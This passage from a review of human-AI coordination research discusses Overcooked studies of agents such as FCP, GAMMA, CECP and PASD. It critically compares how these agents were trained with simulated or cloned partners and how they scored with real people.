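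Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems should both adapt, within limits. Their training method penalizes both the AI's policy and the human's for moving too far from where they started. In a navigation task, pairs trained this way succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 70% when only the AI adapted. But the human was simulated, so the training algorithm could adjust the human's policy directly. With a real person, a designer can restrict only what the AI does, and would need a reliable model of how people respond to the AI to know which restrictions keep the person's behaviour within the limit.

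## Does modelling the partner help in practice with real people?

Researchers have tried three main designs with human partners. The first trains an AI to play with a model of human behaviour. The second trains it with many simulated partners but gives it no explicit way to identify them. In the third, the AI infers what its partner is like during play. Nearly all the tests with people use Overcooked.

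### Practising with a cloned human

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of their five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to clone a human player for an AI to practise with, and the other half to clone a second player that stood in for a human during testing. An AI that practised only with a competent clone tended to let the clone do all the scoring, so in four of the kitchens the AI began with self-play and switched gradually to the clone.

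One comparison agent trained purely through self-play, and another trained in a small population of AI agents. Both scored very well with the partners they had trained with, but with the stand-in human they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated people. The AI that had practised with the clone did much better, though not as well as one that had practised with the stand-in itself.

A planning program depended much more on having the right model. It played well when its model was an exact copy of the stand-in human. When its model was the other clone, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. Carroll and colleagues had made the clones' choices deterministic to keep the planning manageable, so no chance event broke the loop.

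Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one of the three learning agents. The AI that had practised with the clone scored significantly higher overall than the other two. It led in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the others in two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people adapted to their partners. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agents always took the same route to deliver soup, even when the person was in the way, so people learned to stand somewhere else. The clone never adapted like this, so an AI that practised with it could not learn to take advantage of a partner who adapted.

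The result also depends on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games in which people mostly watched the AI or got in its way, perhaps because they wanted to see what would make it fail. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

### Ninety-six partners and no human data

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to do without recordings of people. Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play* or FCP, has two stages:

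1. Thirty-two agents learn separately through self-play. The researchers save three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained.
2. A new agent practises with these 96 partners, which no longer learn. It meets a randomly chosen one in each game.

Agents that train separately settle on different habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise round a ring. The earlier versions represent less skilled players. Including them in practice alongside the fully trained agents raised FCP's average from 4.7 deliveries per game to 10.6 with a cloned human as its partner, and from 1.0 to 8.6 with untrained partners. Increasing the population from 4 agents to 32 raised the average with the cloned human from 8.4 deliveries to 10.6, and 128 agents raised it only to 10.8.

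In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with FCP made significantly more deliveries than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a jointly trained population, or an agent trained with a model cloned from human play. People also preferred FCP to each of these, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved.

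This comparison may have been unfair, because a clone trained on more data might have been a better training partner. Strouse and colleagues had five recorded games per kitchen and split them between a clone for training and a clone for testing, so each learned from about two and a half games. Carroll and colleagues' clones had about eight each.

### Drawing new partners from a learned distribution

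A fixed population contains only as many ways of playing as it has members. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, train a network to produce more. Their method, GAMMA, compresses each recorded game into 16 numbers that describe how a player behaves, then learns to reproduce the player's actions from those numbers. Changing the numbers produces a new partner, whose style may lie between two recorded ones. The AI practises with a different generated partner in each game and is never given the numbers.

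The recordings can come from artificial players, people or both. In the *human-adaptive* version, the network learns mainly from artificial players. The researchers then adjust it with a few recordings of people and draw numbers close to the average for those people.

Eighty people played one-minute games with nine agents in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and *Multi-strategy Counter*. The second offers both onion and tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the pot. The table gives average scores for seven of the agents. MEP (Maximum Entropy Population) resembles FCP but also encourages the training partners to behave differently from one another.

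| What the AI practised with | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26 | 34 |
| Partners generated from FCP population | 58 | 65 |
| MEP population | 76 | 64 |
| Partners generated from MEP population | 81 | 88 |
| Cloned human | 54 | 85 |
| Partners generated from human recordings | 60 | 78 |
| Human-adaptive version | 91 | 93 |

Generated partners usually helped, but their gain over the MEP population was not significant in Counter Circuit. In Multi-strategy Counter, partners generated from human recordings gave a lower score than a plain clone, though that difference was not significant either.

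The human-adaptive version scored highest in both kitchens, but by less than the paper's text suggests. Liang and colleagues write that it beat the most competitive alternatives by 60% and 43%. In their table, it beat the best agent trained without generated partners by about 20% in Counter Circuit (15 points, less than the value of one soup) and 9% in Multi-strategy Counter. The 9% lead was not significant.

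Practising with a cloned human also worked better than FCP in both kitchens, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues found. The FCP population here came from 8 self-play agents instead of 32, and the two studies used different networks and learning algorithms. So the value of human data seems to depend on the amount of data, the kitchen and the quality of the simulated alternatives.

How researchers use the human data also matters. In an earlier round of tests with people, Liang and colleagues adjusted the network to human recordings in two ways. Adjusting only the part that produces actions gave 83 points in Counter Circuit and 104 in Multi-strategy Counter, while adjusting the whole network gave 92 and 34. They suspect that the whole network had fitted too closely to a handful of recordings. In later simulations, limiting more strongly how far the network could change largely solved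 the problem.

### The studies of 2026

The methods so far train a separate agent for each kitchen. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues wondered whether an agent trained in many kitchens would have to learn more general ways of coordinating. Later work on a method called Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) supported this idea by showing that agents trained through self-play in many generated kitchens could also work with people.

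In November 2026, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* described an agent, CECP, that trains in varied, generated kitchens with early, middle and late versions of six self-play agents as partners. CECP also learns to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does.

The researchers recruited 73 people and assigned each to one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. CECP earned a significantly higher average score than each of the other five agents, even though four of them had trained in these kitchens and CECP had not trained in either. Participants rated CECP as more adaptive than the other agents, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

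The agents that CECP beat included PACE, which explicitly learns to identify its partner. PACE had trained in one kitchen at a time and CECP in many, so an agent with explicit partner identification can lose to one with broader training. Because their training differed, the result doesn't show that identifying the partner is useless.

Six months earlier, *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) tested an agent called PASD. Its upper level selects one of its learned skills (five or six, depending on the kitchen), and its lower level carries the skill out. During training, PASD earns a bonus when a skill looks similar across partners and different from the other skills. This should stop the skills from all becoming the same behaviour.

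Of the 25 people recruited, 19 completed two 20-minute sessions, one with PASD and one with HiPT, an earlier agent that also divides its play into skills. The last column of the table gives PASD's scores with a cloned human as its partner.

| Kitchen | HiPT with people | PASD with people | PASD with a cloned human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 | 150 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 | 113 |
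| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 | 44 |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 | 44 |

Ahmad and colleagues report an improvement over HiPT of 22% to 47%, but the averages in their table imply 30% to 75%. The largest percentage improvement was in Forced Coordination, where the difference was only 15 points.

HiPT was also a fairly weak baseline. FCP had outscored it in all five kitchens when the partner was a model trained to imitate human play, but Ahmad and colleagues left FCP out of the human study to keep the sessions short. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would do better with PASD than with an agent like FCP, which had only practised with varied partners.

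Part of PASD's advantage may also come from its training rewards. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, PASD lost 20 points during training whenever its partner delivered a soup. The penalty was meant to encourage PASD to do complementary work, but it also gave PASD a reason to make the deliveries itself.

### Scoring well without anticipating anyone

A high team score doesn't prove that the AI anticipated its partner. Suppose two cooks can work independently in a kitchen, and each can make four soups in a game. If the AI keeps getting stuck, the person makes four soups and the team earns 80 points. If the AI makes its own four soups and stays out of the way, the team earns 160, so the AI can double the score without predicting anything about the person. If the two anticipate each other and divide the work well, they might make ten soups and earn 200.

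Working alone can account for a sizeable score in the real game too. Carroll and colleagues estimated that one person playing alone in Cramped Room could earn about 220 points in 1,200 steps by delivering 11 soups.

People may also see anticipation in an agent that has no explicit model of them. One participant in Liang and colleagues' study said of an agent trained with generated partners, "The agent figured out the next step I would have done." The agent had a memory, so it could have learned to use the person's earlier actions. But it could also have taken the most useful next step without predicting what the person would do. When a soup is nearly ready and nobody has a dish, an agent may fetch one whether or not it anticipates the person's actions.

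Practising with a clone could also help for reasons unrelated to predicting people. Carroll and colleagues considered whether a clone's erratic play helps simply by taking the AI into a wider range of positions. They thought this unlikely, partly because their population-trained agent did poorly, even though training in a population should also make an agent more robust. Later results make the explanation more plausible. FCP benefited greatly from practising with weak and untrained partners, and Gessler and colleagues found that unfamiliar positions caused much of the apparent failure to coordinate in Overcooked.

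A more direct test is to change only what the AI knows about its partner. Liang and colleagues gave their AI an estimate of the 16 numbers that described its current partner. In simulation, it learned faster and reached a higher score in Multi-strategy Counter, but then got worse as training continued. They concluded that it had come to rely too heavily on the network that produced the estimates, and did not use this version in their main experiments. Laidlaw and Dragan likewise found that AI partners with a memory of the person's actions did little better than those without one.

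The evidence from CECP is more favourable to anticipation. Its scores with independently trained AI partners clearly fell when the researchers removed the part that predicts the next state, but they did not test this reduced version with people. When CECP played with people, it predicted their movements better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores. The researchers suggest that accuracy and scores may rise together because skilled players both score more and move more predictably.

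CECP changes its play to suit its partner. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it is holding an onion, and the nearer pot contains one onion while the other contains two. With a well-trained partner, CECP usually puts its onion in the nearer pot, and the partner can be expected to add the last one. With a beginner, it tends to walk to the fuller pot and complete the soup itself. The researchers compared its choices in the same states with partners at different stages of training, and found that in all five standard kitchens the choices depended on the partner's skill more than chance could explain.

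These comparisons used artificial partners. With human partners, CECP's internal estimate of skill loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported. This suggests that CECP learns something useful about its partner, although an estimate of general skill is much less specific than a prediction of the partner's next action.

Two other agents that infer the partner while acting, TALENTS and NestRL, have also done well with people. Each outscored the agents it was compared with, but neither study separated the effect of inference from the effect of training.

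### Seeing the partner and predicting the next move

In their household experiment of October 2026, Szlatincsán and colleagues separated the effect of seeing the partner from that of predicting its next action. In some runs, an agent received a short description of what its partner was visibly doing, such as "Picking apple_0", whenever both were in the same room. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with this description, with instructions to predict, with both, and with neither.

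| Model | Neither | Sees partner | Predicts partner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 | 58.8 | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 | 76.2 | 72.9 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4 | 81.2 | 76.0 | 79.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 78.4 |

Seeing the partner had little effect on the success rate but reduced wasted work for all four models. The share of actions that moved things unnecessarily fell from 44% to 33% for Gemini, from 38% to 28% for DeepSeek, and by about three or four percentage points for the Llama models.

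Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that prediction lowered success rates because the agents committed too early. An agent that expects its partner to move a plate might leave it alone, and if the prediction is wrong, nobody moves the plate. Consistent with this, prediction reduced unnecessary work in 11 of 16 comparisons.

For Gemini and DeepSeek, prediction did less harm when they could see the partner. Seeing the partner also made predictions more accurate. With it, the larger Llama model predicted the type of action correctly about 14 percentage points more often, but only about 7 points more often under the stricter score, which gives no credit for naming an action already in progress.

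The experiment also tested having the agents share what they knew about the location and condition of objects whenever they met. This shortened tasks by up to 25% and had little effect on the success rate of the three stronger models. An AI may therefore coordinate better by knowing more about the home, without knowing more about its partner's intentions.

These findings favour reacting to the partner over making explicit forecasts, at least for language models that have not practised the task. They don't rule out useful anticipation in an agent such as CECP, which learns over many games which predictions help it act. The agents that saw their partner also got information about the objects in the partner's view, so the benefit did not come only from watching what the partner did. Each setting was run only once, so the small increases in success from seeing the partner could be due to chance.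 All the partners were language models, whereas a person might notice the untouched plate and move it.

### How well cloned humans replace people

Clones of human players are convenient test partners, but they give an advantage to an AI that practised with a clone made in the same way. Liang and colleagues therefore left such agents out of their main simulated comparison. When they did test one with a clone, the human-adaptive version of GAMMA did not score much higher. With real people in Counter Circuit, GAMMA scored 91 and the agent trained with a clone scored 54.

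Scores with a clone can also give the wrong idea of which kitchens are difficult. PASD scored higher in Cramped Room than in Asymmetric Advantages when it played with a clone, but lower when it played with people. PASD still did better than HiPT in all five kitchens, both with the clone and with people. A clone may therefore help researchers choose between agents even when it predicts scores with people badly.

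Some of the difference comes from flaws in the clones, which learn from few games and may get stuck repeating the same action. Carroll and colleagues made theirs take a random action after three steps in the same position. A memoryless clone also can't learn from the AI's earlier behaviour, so testing with one doesn't show how the AI copes with a partner who is adapting to it.

### Short games and small samples

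Most of these studies used very short games. Games lasted a minute in the studies by Strouse and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues, and the CECP study used 200 steps per agent, half as many as Carroll and colleagues used. An AI that needs several minutes to learn about its partner would have little time to benefit. An AI that quickly recognizes a few broad ways of playing might do well at first but have no further advantage after an hour.

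People also learn during the tests. About half of Liang and colleagues' participants described themselves as new to Overcooked, and scores rose as participants played more games. The agents appeared in random order, so this learning did not consistently favour one of them. But as with NestRL, the scores partly reflect how well people adapted to the AI.

The samples are small once split by agent or kitchen. Carroll and colleagues had 60 participants, or about 20 per agent, and the CECP study had roughly 36 per kitchen. PASD's results come from 19 people. These three studies, like those of FCP and GAMMA, recruited participants through online platforms, so we can learn little from them about, for example, colleagues who already know each other's working habits.

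Scores can also hide how partners share the work. Carroll and colleagues pointed out that people can compensate for an awkward partner. In Strouse and colleagues' study, teams delivered about as many soups with the population-trained agent as with the clone-trained agent, but people significantly preferred the clone-trained agent. In Szlatincsán and colleagues' household tasks, the robot completed more than half of the subtasks in every run, but it usually finished first and left the simulated human to work alone. A real person might not consider that good teamwork, even if the task succeeded.

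Overcooked leaves out much of what makes cooperation difficult. The AI is given the scoring rules, so it never has to work out what its partner wants. Strouse and colleagues warn that an agent trained without human data may be a poor partner if people don't approach a task the way its reward function assumes.

### Why researchers still use these tests

Learning algorithms need far more practice than people can provide. Each CECP agent trained for three billion steps. Strouse and colleagues' human games ran at 300 steps a minute, so one person would have to play for about 19 years without a break to provide that much practice. Simulated partners make this training possible and let researchers discard weak agents before testing them with people.

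The game is unrealistically simple, since both players can see the whole kitchen and share a score, but this lets researchers study coordination without also having to solve perception or conflicts of interest. They can also change one part of an agent and run thousands of identical games to see what difference it makes, which would be impractical with people.

A shared test also makes it easier to notice when findings conflict. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* counts more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study coordination with unfamiliar partners. Because Liang and colleagues tested FCP and a cloned human in one of the standard kitchens, they could show that Strouse and colleagues' ranking did not always hold. The CECP paper suggests testing the method next in newer versions of the game that hide some information from the players.
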